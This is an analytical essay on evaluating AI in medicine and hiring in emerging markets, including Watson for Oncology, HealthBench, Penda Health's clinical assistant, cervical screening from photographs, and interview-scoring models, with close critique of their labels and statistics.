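Three studies in the review by Wu and colleagues compared survival between patients whose treatment matched the program's advice and patients whose treatment did not. All three found that the matched patients lived longer. In Qingdao they survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After adjustment for cancer stage and two features of the tumour, they died at 0.374 times the rate of the others, with a 95% range of 0.220 to 0.634. (The paper's abstract gives 0.312, which is the unadjusted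 figure.)

This is weak evidence that following the program saves lives. The researchers entered the patients' details after treatment, so the program did not influence anyone's care. Doctors also tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is unusually ill or frail. In Qingdao, agreement was 77% for stage I cancers and 48% for stage IV. Adjusting for stage cannot remove differences in health among patients at the same stage.

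The drug S-1 gives another reason for doubt. Half of the unmatched patients received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues consider about as good as the combination the program offered. If those patients died at the same rate as matched patients, the other half must have died at more than four times that rate to produce the overall result. Differences in how ill the patients were seem a more likely explanation than such a large treatment effect.

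The 2022 paper in JMIR Cancer by Emani and co-authors does not settle the question, because it reviews doctors' opinions of the program and does not measure patient outcomes. IBM Watson Health also funded the paper. In one survey it covers, 86.3% of 51 Chinese oncologists approved of the program's quality, but two thirds wanted it to include locally available treatments. Doctors in Mexico departed from the program's advice because of cost and national guidelines.

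None of the 26 studies in the 2026 review was a randomized trial. IBM eventually dropped Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health, the division that had made the program, to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

### Invented conversations and 262 physicians

Developers of medical AI still use invented cases, but they now consult many more doctors. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well chatbots answer health questions. A language model wrote most of its 5,000 conversations from physicians' lists of situations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries then wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers.

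For each conversation, the physicians listed criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid, rather than picking one correct treatment, and gave each criterion points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks a chatbot's answer against the list, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum. Several different answers can therefore score well. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese alternative, puts the median number of these criteria at 11 per conversation.

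Although 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench, the criteria for any one conversation may reflect the opinions of only some of them. If every conversation had a single author, each physician would have written the criteria for about 19 conversations on average, and one doctor's habits could decide what counts as a good answer. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test based on published guidelines, objects that HealthBench's criteria are not formally linked to the medical evidence. HealthBench still uses expert opinion as a proxy, as Watson did.

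Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, examined whether HealthBench suits Japan. They found that 82% of its conversations would fit unchanged, but only 39% of its grading criteria would. They concluded that standards for a good answer vary between countries much more than the questions do.

The contrast is probably less stark than it looks. Their counts for the criteria add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so they seem to have classified each conversation's whole list at once. A list of 11 criteria needs adjusting if even one does. If 92% of individual criteria suited Japan, and the unsuitable ones were spread at random, about 39% of the lists would need no change. In addition, an AI model did the classifying, and Japanese doctors might have judged differently. GPT-4.1's score fell only from 0.479 in English to 0.446 in Japanese, though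 part of that drop may reflect the translation.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

A test like HealthBench cannot measure what happens to patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried to measure this for an assistant called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the patient's record as the clinical officer fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinical officer must read but can overrule.

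Penda put Kenyan guidelines, local conditions and examples of each signal into the model's instructions instead of retraining it on Kenyan cases. It revised the instructions when the assistant called for tests the clinics did not have. Revising instructions is much quicker than writing hundreds of new training cases for each disease.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the assistant. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians.

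The assistant had little effect on treatment errors until Penda coached its staff. In the first month, clinical officers left red warnings unresolved about as often as colleagues who could not see them. After Penda began sharing individual results and appointing staff to encourage use of the assistant, the share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% among those who could not see the warnings.

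The ratings are an unreliable label, however. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only modestly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the assistant and 49% with it. Yet 4.3% of patients seen without it, and 3.8% of those seen with it, said eight days later that they were not feeling better. That difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. The raters also saw only the written record, so the assistant could have improved their ratings by prompting fuller notes, even where the care was the same.

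A second trial made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

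| Outcome | With assistant | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, but the odds of failure were lower after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the assistant group and 9% of the others. The trial found no significant effect on treatment failure. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

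The same physicians also rated the quality of 2,000 records, and here the assistant did clearly better. With the assistant, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

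In this trial, physicians' ratings of the records improved, but there was no detectable change in patients' health. Better ratings may still lead to better health eventually. The researchers designed the trial to detect a large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so a trial of that size is conceivable, but the researchers decided not to extend this one because of the logistics and resources required.

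## Cervical cancer screening from photographs

Cervical cancer kills more than 300,000 women a year, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. Nearly every case begins with a lasting infection by human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus. The infection can lead to a long precancerous stage, and screening aims to find women during this stage, when a nurse or doctor can still destroy or remove the abnormal tissue. Where laboratories are scarce, a health worker usually wipes the cervix with dilute acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and looks for patches that turn white. This test is cheap and gives an immediate answer, but health workers vary widely in how well they do it. *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images* (Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which the test's sensitivity, the share of precancers it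 detects, ranged from 22% to 91%.

Automated visual evaluation is an attempt to do better by having a program classify a photograph of the cervix. A pathologist can check the answer by examining cervical tissue, which is an advantage over Watson for Oncology, whose trainers had only doctors' opinions to work from.

### The Costa Rican photographs

*An Observational Study of Deep Learning and Automated Evaluation of Cervical Images* (2019) used records of 9,406 women aged 18 to 94 in Guanacaste, Costa Rica, whom researchers had followed from 1993 to 2000. The US National Cancer Institute and Global Good, a fund at the company Intellectual Ventures, used the institute's archive of more than 60,000 photographs from the project to train a neural network to recognize precancer.

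The model had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for experts looking at the photographs and 0.71 for the conventional Pap test, in which a specialist examines cells under a microscope. HPV testing had an AUC of 0.82, according to The ASCO Post. The institute's announcement, *AI approach outperformed human experts in identifying cervical precancer*, called the method "ideal" for countries with few medical resources because health workers could use it with a cell phone and minimal training.

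Hu and colleagues explain that a small team of highly trained nurses had instead taken the Costa Rican photographs with a cerviscope, a fixed-focus film camera with a ring of light around the lens, which is no longer made. The institute planned to retrain the model on photographs from other cameras and of women from other countries, explaining that the cervix looks slightly different in different regions. Later tests suggested that the camera was a bigger problem than these regional differences.

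### Problems the developers found

Mark Schiffman, the 2019 study's senior author, and other researchers at the institute later described the method's weaknesses in *The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening* (Desai, Befano and colleagues, 2021). They begin with overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training photographs. Developers usually check successive versions of a model on a "validation" set and keep the version that does best, so its score on that set is too high. One model trained on the Guanacaste photographs had an AUC of 0.94 on the validation set but 0.86 on photographs that the developers had held back completely. Even the held-back photographs came from the same study and the same kind of camera.

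A model could also give opposite results for two photographs of the same woman taken moments apart. A slight movement of the camera changes the pixel values, which can be enough to change the result from "precancer" to "normal" when the picture is ambiguous. Models tended to work well only with the camera used for their training photographs.

The programs also returned a result for any picture. In unpublished tests on photographs from Nigeria, a model returned "negative" for a badly blurred image, for one in which a polyp hid the area where most cervical cancers start, and for one that did not show a cervix. A woman could have been reassured by a result that was not based on an image of her cervix. Desai and colleagues warned that companies were already selling such products without much evidence that they worked.

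### A doctor's impression or a tissue diagnosis

Developers can label a photograph with a doctor's impression of it or with a pathologist's report on tissue from the same woman. Impressions are much easier to collect. Xue, Novetsky and colleagues (2020) had cancer specialists label 7,587 photographs of 3,221 women by eye for a smartphone version of the method, described in *A demonstration of automated visual evaluation of cervical images*.

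Experienced gynaecologists disagree about which changes are precancerous, and a model trained on their impressions learns their mistakes. If they tend to mistake severe inflammation for precancer, the model will too, and a held-out test against their labels will count those mistakes as correct. Agreement with doctors was a poor measure of the quality of Watson's advice for the same reason.

A tissue diagnosis is closer to the target, which is whether a woman has a lesion likely to become cancer without treatment. Pathologists grade lesions as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) 1, 2 or 3. Desai and colleagues consider CIN3 a reasonably reproducible diagnosis but are wary of CIN2, which pathologists diagnose less consistently and which includes many changes that would disappear on their own. In many studies, researchers still count CIN2 as precancer because it gives them more cases.

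Biopsies can also mislead, because a pathologist sees only the tissue a doctor removes. A single biopsy from the worst-looking patch may miss the precancer, so Desai and colleagues recommend taking several. Women whose cervix looks healthy rarely have a biopsy, so biopsy results are selective labels, like repayment records that exist only for approved loans. But here the decision to collect the label depends on how the cervix looks to the doctor, the judgment that the biopsy was meant to replace. For "normal" photographs, Desai and colleagues prefer those of women with a negative HPV test, which almost rules out precancer for about five years.

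### Clear cases and the "indeterminate" class

A developer could include only women with CIN3 in the diseased group and only HPV-negative women in the healthy group. The labels would be very reliable, but the test would be too easy because it would leave out the infections, inflammation and minor changes that doctors also find hard to judge. When Desai and colleagues added photographs of these equivocal cases to a test, the model's scores for women with and without precancer overlapped much more.

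Suppose a model ranks a woman with precancer above a woman without it 95% of the time when both photographs are clear, but only 65% of the time when either is equivocal. A test on only clear photographs gives an AUC of 0.95. If half the photographs in each group are equivocal, the same model's AUC falls to 0.725, because only a quarter of the possible pairs consist of two clear photographs.

Leaving equivocal cases out of training is less clearly a mistake. Desai and colleagues found that models trained without such photographs gave erratic results on them. But Hu and colleagues tried several training sets in Zambia and got the best results when the healthy examples were negative on both the HPV test and visual inspection. They still tested every version on the full range of women, so they could see whether the simpler training set made performance worse.

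The institute's researchers and their partners instead added a third class, "indeterminate", for equivocal photographs. In *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening*, Ahmed, Befano and colleagues (2023) trained models on 17,013 photographs from 9,462 women in five studies. The penalty during training grew with the square of the distance between classes, so calling a precancer normal carried four times the penalty of calling it indeterminate. The best model also used Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several runs of the network with different parts randomly switched off.

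| Model | Precancers classed as normal | Extreme errors, all women | Opposite results from two photographs of one woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 32.2% | 21.8% | 12.5% |
| Three classes | 8.8% | 5.9% | 0.95% |
| Three classes, with dropout | 5.9% | 3.4% | 0.69% |

An extreme error is a precancer classed as normal or the reverse. Part of the improvement from adding an indeterminate class is automatic, because every error a two-class model makes is extreme. The third class can still help patients, because a woman with an indeterminate result can have another examination instead of being sent home with a wrong "normal". The drawback depends on how many women need that extra examination.

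About 65% of the women in the collection came from two studies in Costa Rica and the rest from American and European studies, so none came from Africa or Asia. Combining the best model's result with the woman's HPV type gave an AUC of 0.89, but only among HPV-positive women from the original Guanacaste study, for whom HPV type alone scored about 0.72. Among HPV-positive women from all five studies, the combination scored 0.68, only 0.02 more than HPV type alone. Ahmed and colleagues prefer the Guanacaste figure because those women resemble an ordinary screening population, while the other studies drew on women referred to specialists. That is reasonable for a screening tool, but the evidence for a large benefit came from the place where the method began.

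### A new phone

In the next test, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, ran the unchanged 2023 model on photographs of 580 women in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand. The photographs were taken at clinics with a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone. The researchers also trained a version of the model on data that included phone photographs from the other five countries, and tested it on the Bolivian women.

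| Training photographs | Test photographs | AUC, normal against the rest | AUC, precancer against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older cameras | Older cameras | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Older cameras | New phone, six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Older cameras and new phone, five countries | New phone, Bolivia | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The unchanged model classified none of the photographs taken with the new phone as normal. It still gave similar scores to repeat photographs of the same woman, so the consistency of its scores was not evidence that they were right.

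A change of camera can produce a population error even if the women are the same. The model's only input is pixels, and images from a new camera can contain patterns that were rare or absent in training. The model then has to extrapolate, as a credit model does for the kinds of applicants the lender has always refused.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the camera matters more than the country, and that a clinic in a new country needs no retraining if it uses a familiar camera. The Bolivian result supports this only modestly. An AUC of 0.70 is not much better than 0.65, and the Bolivian test included 88 women, 15 of whom had precancer or cancer. With a sample that small, sampling error alone gives the AUC of 0.79 a 95% range of roughly 0.65 to 0.93.

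They then added phone photographs to the training set in stages and tested each new version on 230 other women photographed with the same phone. The AUC levelled off at around 0.9. The largest addition covered 350 women, of whom 140 were normal, 140 were indeterminate and 70 had precancer or cancer. The share of women the model misclassified fell from 65.7% when the added photographs included 13 precancer cases to 27.8% when they included 70. Desai and colleagues put the prevalence of precancer at about 1% in the general population, so a clinic might have to screen 7,000 women to find 70 cases.

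The plateau of 0.9 may also be too high. Of the 219 women with precancer or cancer, 154 came from Brazil, and no one in the other two classes did. Kenya provided no normal cases. A retrained model could therefore raise its score by recognizing the lighting or equipment in Brazilian clinics. The Bolivian test avoids this problem because all the women came from one country, and its scores were lower.

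### Zambia, then five African countries

The Zambian study gives a cleaner comparison of cameras. Between 2019 and 2021, nurses at eight public clinics screened 8,204 women, more than half of whom had HIV, and photographed the cervix with one of two inexpensive Samsung phones, the J8 or the A21s. Hu and colleagues built their final model from 13,484 A21s photographs of 5,188 women, holding back a quarter for testing. The model reached an AUC of 0.91, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86% (the share of women without precancer whom it correctly cleared).

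On photographs from the J8, the same model's AUC was 0.79. Both phones came from the same manufacturer, and nurses used them in the same screening programme, so a change of country cannot explain the drop. Old photographs were still useful for adapting to a new phone. A model trained on 197 A21s photographs and 1,041 J8 photographs had an AUC of 0.87, the same as one trained on 790 A21s photographs. But phone models are sold for only a few years, so a health service would have to keep collecting new photographs and biopsies.

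Hu and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the 85% sensitivity figure. Only women with visible white patches had a biopsy, and the researchers counted everyone else as free of precancer. If the nurses and the model both missed a precancer, it was counted as a correct negative. The researchers also removed out-of-focus photographs by hand, which a busy clinic might not do.

The same group then tested a phone tool in Malawi, Rwanda, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Phiri and Parham report the results in *Performance of an artificial intelligence-based tool for cervical precancer screening*, which covers 24,447 women attending routine screening in 2022 and early 2023. They could confirm the final status of 18,086 women, of whom 2.9% had CIN2 or worse. The tool's sensitivity was 60.1%, well below the Zambian figure, and its specificity was 81.9%. The table applies these results to 10,000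 women, of whom 290 would have CIN2 or worse.

| Test | Lesions found, out of 290 | Women without such a lesion who test positive |
|---|---|---|
| Naked eye | 106 | 563 |
| Phone tool | 174 | 1,758 |
| Positive on either | 208 | 2,039 |
| HPV test | 262 | 1,932 |

The tool found many lesions that health workers missed but also raised about three times as many false alarms. The HPV test found more lesions and raised fewer false alarms than visual inspection and the phone tool used together. The case for using the phone tool alone therefore depends on cost and on how hard HPV tests are to get.

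These figures also allow a rough estimate of the Zambian biopsy rule's effect. The overlap between the tests implies that the tool detected 68% of the lesions visible to the naked eye and 56% of the others. If the researchers had confirmed only the visible lesions, as in Zambia, they would have reported a sensitivity of about 68% instead of 60%. Selective labels would then account for about 8 points of the 25-point drop from 85%. The estimate is rough because the Zambian nurses looked at magnified digital photographs, which reveal more than the naked eye. Most of the remaining drop probably came from moving to new clinics, though the Zambian figure was also calculated at the cutoff that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

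### PAVE

The National Cancer Institute and its partners now use the photograph as a second test. In their HPV-Automated Visual Evaluation (PAVE) study, women collect their own vaginal sample for an inexpensive HPV test, and only those who test positive need a photograph. The HPV test sorts the virus into four groups by cancer risk, and the model classifies the photograph as normal, indeterminate or severe. Clinics take the photographs with a dedicated device, the Iris, so the model doesn't have to be adapted to each new phone.

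The study also reduces the problem of selective labels, because its protocol refers every HPV-positive woman for a biopsy, whatever her cervix looks like. It uses the stricter tissue label too, counting only CIN3 or worse as positive.

The first results, from 1,832 HPV-positive women at nine sites in Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa and Asia, appeared in *Initial evaluation of a new cervical screening strategy combining human papillomavirus genotyping* (Befano, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that HPV type and the model's result each predicted precancer independently, and called for demonstration projects. In June 2026, De Sanjosé presented a larger analysis, *Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer*. PAVE had enrolled 50,450 women, and 7,535 HPV-positive women had complete data. The risk of CIN3 or worse ranged from 1.8%, for women with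 the least dangerous HPV types and a photograph the model rated normal, to 42.6%, for women with HIV, the most dangerous type (HPV16) and a photograph rated severe.

That range would let a clinic with few resources treat the women at highest risk first, but it does not show how much the photograph adds, because the groups at its two extremes also differ in HPV type and HIV status. Among all the HPV-positive women analysed, the risk was 12.2% for those with HIV and 5.9% for the others.

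Missing data could also distort the reported risks. At the reported infection rates, at least 13,600 of the women enrolled would have tested positive, so the analysis covers at most about 55% of those who tested positive. If women who felt well were less likely to come back for a biopsy, for example, these risks would be too high. As of June 2026, PAVE had measured how well the method sorts women by risk, but had not reported whether using it leads to better treatment or fewer cancers.

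### Unreadable photographs in Thai eye clinics

Google's software for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, had a related problem in Thai clinics, where it rejected many photographs as unreadable. Desai and colleagues describe an eye-screening program that was highly accurate in a computer laboratory but could not read a large share of clinic photographs, partly because lighting varied between clinics and affected how far patients' pupils opened. Sometimes a single photograph could not capture the whole retina. Slow internet connections also delayed results from programs that ran on remote servers, so the cervical screening researchers want their model to run on the device.

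The early cervical model returned "negative" for bad photographs. Rejecting them is safer because staff then know that the patient still needs an examination. But the patient may have to travel to a specialist, and some will not go. Suppose a program detects 90% of disease in readable photographs and rejects a fifth of all photographs. If disease is equally common among rejected and readable photographs, and no rejected patient gets another examination, the clinic finds only 72% of cases. The measured detection rate would still be 90% if the evaluation left out the rejected photographs.

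## Job interviews scored by raters in two countries

Employers with thousands of applicants often ask them to record answers to set questions on a webcam, and some use software to score the recordings. To build this software, developers can pay people to grade recorded interviews, then train a model to predict the grades from the candidates' faces, voices and words. The label is therefore a rater's impression of a candidate, although the target is how well the candidate would do the job.

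Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020), in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, describe how Aspiring Minds, an Indian assessment company, labeled video interviews. The company collected 5,845 videos from 810 job seekers in India, the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere in Europe. Raters with backgrounds in recruitment, training or workplace psychology graded qualities such as confidence and positive emotion. Each prospective rater first graded 50 videos, and the company kept the 31 raters whose grades agreed well enough with the others'. At least five raters graded each video, and the average of their grades became the label.

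Dropping raters who disagree makes the labels more consistent, but it can remove a minority view. Suppose 20 raters come from one country and 10 from another, and grades correlate at 0.7 within a country but only 0.35 between countries. The average correlation with the other raters is then 0.58 for someone in the larger group and 0.46 for someone in the smaller one. Aspiring Minds used a threshold of 0.5, which would exclude all ten raters from the second country. The company recruited raters of several ethnic backgrounds, but this would help only if they stayed in the pool.

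The finished scores predicted interview results at three companies. Because interview results also rest on impressions, this shows agreement between two sets of impressions, much like the agreement between Watson for Oncology and local doctors.

### Why job outcomes are missing

There is less evidence of failure in deployed hiring systems in emerging markets than in credit and health systems. Lenders routinely record repayments and hospitals record diagnoses, but employers rarely keep a comparable record of how well each hire did the job, and they never see how rejected candidates would have done. The lack of documented failures is therefore weak evidence that hiring systems work.

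A working paper by Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, suggests checking graders' ratings against performance records from three or five years after hiring, but says these would be very difficult to obtain. For rejected candidates, it suggests checking LinkedIn for promotions at other companies. Nobody has done either check for the interviews in the paper, so its findings show how graders differ but not which graders were right.

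### American and Indian graders

Aspiring Minds gave the researchers 100 interviews, chosen at random from its collection of interviews with 810 candidates. The people interviewed were 47 women and 53 men, all Indian. The American graders were 926 adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and they did not need hiring experience. The 1,133 Indian graders worked full-time and had experience in human resources.

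Each grader assessed three randomly chosen candidates from a transcript, an audio recording or a video, and rated the likelihood of hiring each one from 1 to 7. The graders also answered questionnaires about their numeracy, decision-making and political attitudes. The analysis covers 1,859 American and 2,637 Indian grades from the audio and video versions. The table shows how the grades varied with each trait.

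| Grader's trait | American graders | Indian graders |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in feelings when deciding | Higher marks | Higher marks |
| Seeking the best option, not a good-enough one | Higher marks | Higher marks |
| Belief in their own culture's superiority | Higher marks | Higher marks |
| Patriotism | Lower marks | No significant effect |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | Higher marks | No significant effect |
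| Support for women's rights | No significant effect | Lower marks |
| Numeracy | Reported as both higher and lower | No significant effect |

The paper reports in its results that more numerate Americans gave higher marks, but in its conclusions that they gave lower ones. In one version of the analysis, numeracy and patriotism both had what the researchers call large negative effects. The discussion covers which graders were generous, but not whether Americans or Indians were stricter overall.

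The differences between the columns may not be cultural. The Indian raters had hiring experience and shared a nationality with the candidates, while the American raters came from the general public. Only 317 of the 1,133 Indian raters passed the survey company's attention checks. The researchers kept everyone and report that excluding those who failed did not change the results.

### What a model would learn from each group

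In automated interviewing, both the candidates and the raters can change. In the terms used for loans, the population term is the average grade American raters would give a given kind of interview minus the average grade Indian raters would give it. The proxy term is the Indian raters' grade minus the candidate's actual performance, on the same scale.

Most of the effects in the table would do little harm to candidates. As with the honesty questionnaires, adding the same amount to everyone's mark doesn't change their ranking, so more generous raters would affect hiring decisions only if the employer used a fixed pass mark.

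The order of candidates changes when raters treat some of them differently. Suppose one candidate gives a detailed answer in a strong Indian accent, and another gives a vaguer answer in an accent familiar to Americans. American raters give the first candidate a 4 and the second a 5, while Indian raters give the first a 6 and the second a 5. A model trained on the American grades would rank the second candidate higher, although Indian recruiters would prefer the first.

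The experiment found one sign of such an effect. Among Indian graders, but not American ones, the effect of cultural elitism depended strongly on the candidate's gender. A model trained on Indian grades could therefore rank men and women differently from one trained on American grades. Graders also answered a survey question about how strong each candidate's accent was, but the paper does not discuss their answers.

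A more direct test would be to rank the 100 candidates by their average American grade, then by their average Indian grade, and compare the two rankings. The audio and video versions had about 19 American and 26 Indian grades per candidate, enough for a useful comparison. The paper does not discuss such a comparison, and the researchers did not train separate models on the two sets of grades. The experiment shows that graders differ systematically, but not how many candidates would gain or lose from a change of graders.

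Teodorescu and colleagues also conclude that machine scoring corrects for many of the graders' biases. They subtracted each human grade from a machine's score for the same candidate and found that grader traits that raised the human grade lowered the difference. This would happen with any machine, even one that gave every candidate a 4. The graders saw candidates at random, so the machine's score for a candidate was unrelated to who the human grader was. A grader trait that adds half a point to human grades must therefore take about half a point off the difference.

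The machine learned from grades given by a different set of human raters, so it could have picked up any bias they shared. The researchers propose measuring raters' traits and adjusting their grades before training. They assume that an ideal rater would have none of the traits linked to bias, but without data on job performance, they cannot show that such raters choose better employees.

### British and Indian answers scored by language models

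Instead of using human raters, an employer can now ask a general-purpose language model to grade an interview. The model judges answers by standards it picked up in its general training. Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, tested this kind of grading with 100 Indian job seekers and 100 from the United Kingdom and Ireland. Each person recorded answers to five general interview questions. The researchers transcribed the answers automatically, removed names and places, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to score them from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Technical problems left 99 Indian transcripts and 95 from the United Kingdom and Ireland.

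Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. The two middle columns of the table, calculated from the published test statistics, give the chance that a randomly chosen British transcript would outscore a randomly chosen Indian one, counting a tie as half a win. If the groups scored equally well, that chance would be 50%.

| Quality | GPT-4o | Gemini | British advantage after adjusting for language, in points |
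|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% | 0.83 |

All the gaps were statistically significant except Gemini's for self-promotion. The adjustment in the last column accounts for sentence length, ease of reading, variety of vocabulary, and the use of hedging and assertive words. Longer sentences and simpler language were both associated with lower scores. Ten more words per sentence, at the same reading ease, were associated with a hireability score about 0.14 points lower. These features explained some of the variation in scores, but a British advantage remained on every quality.

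Rao and colleagues suggest that the models favour Western ways of speaking. That may be true, but the groups also differed in ways that should matter to an employer. The Indians were all students aged 18 to 23, while half the British group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. The British participants were also all native English speakers. The adjustment covered language but not age or experience. Comparing the Indians with the 50 British participants under 30 would be a fairer test. Grades from experienced Indian recruiters would also show whether people who know the local labour market see the same gap.

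The researchers also tested whether names affected GPT-4o's scores by giving each of 50 Indian transcripts eight different names, signalling a man or a woman, North or South India, and an upper or lower caste. Caste and region made no significant difference. Gender had small effects on two of the four qualities, but these disappeared in follow-up comparisons. All the names were Indian, so the test doesn't show how the model would treat the same answer under a British name. Names could not have caused the main gap, since the researchers had removed them for that comparison.

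Transcription errors are another possible cause. The researchers checked 30% of the transcripts by hand and found that most of the mistakes were in names, though smaller errors could still have affected the language measures. Commercial products have this problem too. According to The Guardian's *People interviewed by AI for jobs face discrimination risks, Australian study warns* (2025), one vendor reported that its software got fewer than 10% of words wrong for American speakers of English but 12% to 22% for non-native speakers with accents from various countries. Only 6% of the job applicants in its training data came from Australia or New Zealand.

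*Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* tested four automatic transcription services on two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. The commercial services were less accurate for some groups than others, but this caused no meaningful bias in the scores given by models trained on the transcripts. A few wrong words may have little effect on a model that scores the general content of an answer.

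### Current employees as the label

Pymetrics, a hiring software company, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each job, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The label was whether someone already held the job, not an interview grade.

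Being a current employee is a doubtful proxy for being good at the job. Some current employees perform badly, and many people in the database might have done well if hired. The model can also learn differences that have nothing to do with the work. If a firm's staff are mostly in their forties and the database is mostly people in their twenties, slower reactions in a game could count in an applicant's favour. And because the employer has already selected its staff, the model may repeat the preferences behind those choices.

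*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position. The researchers applied the American "four-fifths rule", which flags a position if a group's recommendation rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

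| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended across all positions (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Positions flagged | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if flagged positions had treated the group like the most successful one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The overall rates easily satisfy the rule, since 52.5% is 90% of 58.3%. The problem appears only when each position is examined separately. The summary in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but that is the share of their applications, and 30.7% of the applicants were affected. These figures leave out the roughly 60% of applicants who did not report their race, so the true number affected is probably higher.

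Using one vendor also made applicants more likely to be rejected for every position they applied for. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each model had independently rejected people at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Part of the reason is that Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session, or an error shared by several models, could lead to rejection by several employers.

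Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. Their results therefore show unequal outcomes but not how much of the inequality comes from a faulty label. The results also show little about emerging markets. About 6.6% of applicants said they lived in India, but more than half gave no country, and the analysis of race uses American categories.

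### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

The best evidence on outcomes comes from a system that conducted interviews but did not score them. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent used the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. A human recruiter reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to make an offer.

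| Outcome, as a share of all applications | AI interviewer (40,103) | Human interviewer (13,557) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

The AI interviews led to 12% more offers and 17% more people still in the job after a month. Most of the second increase follows from the first, because a firm that makes more offers will usually end up with more employees. Of the people who received offers, 55.6% were still employed after a month in the AI group and 53.1% in the human group, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in eight. Among those who started work, the figure was 82% in both groups. (Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in retention among people who started the job, but that figure applies to people who accepted an offer, some of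 whom never started.)

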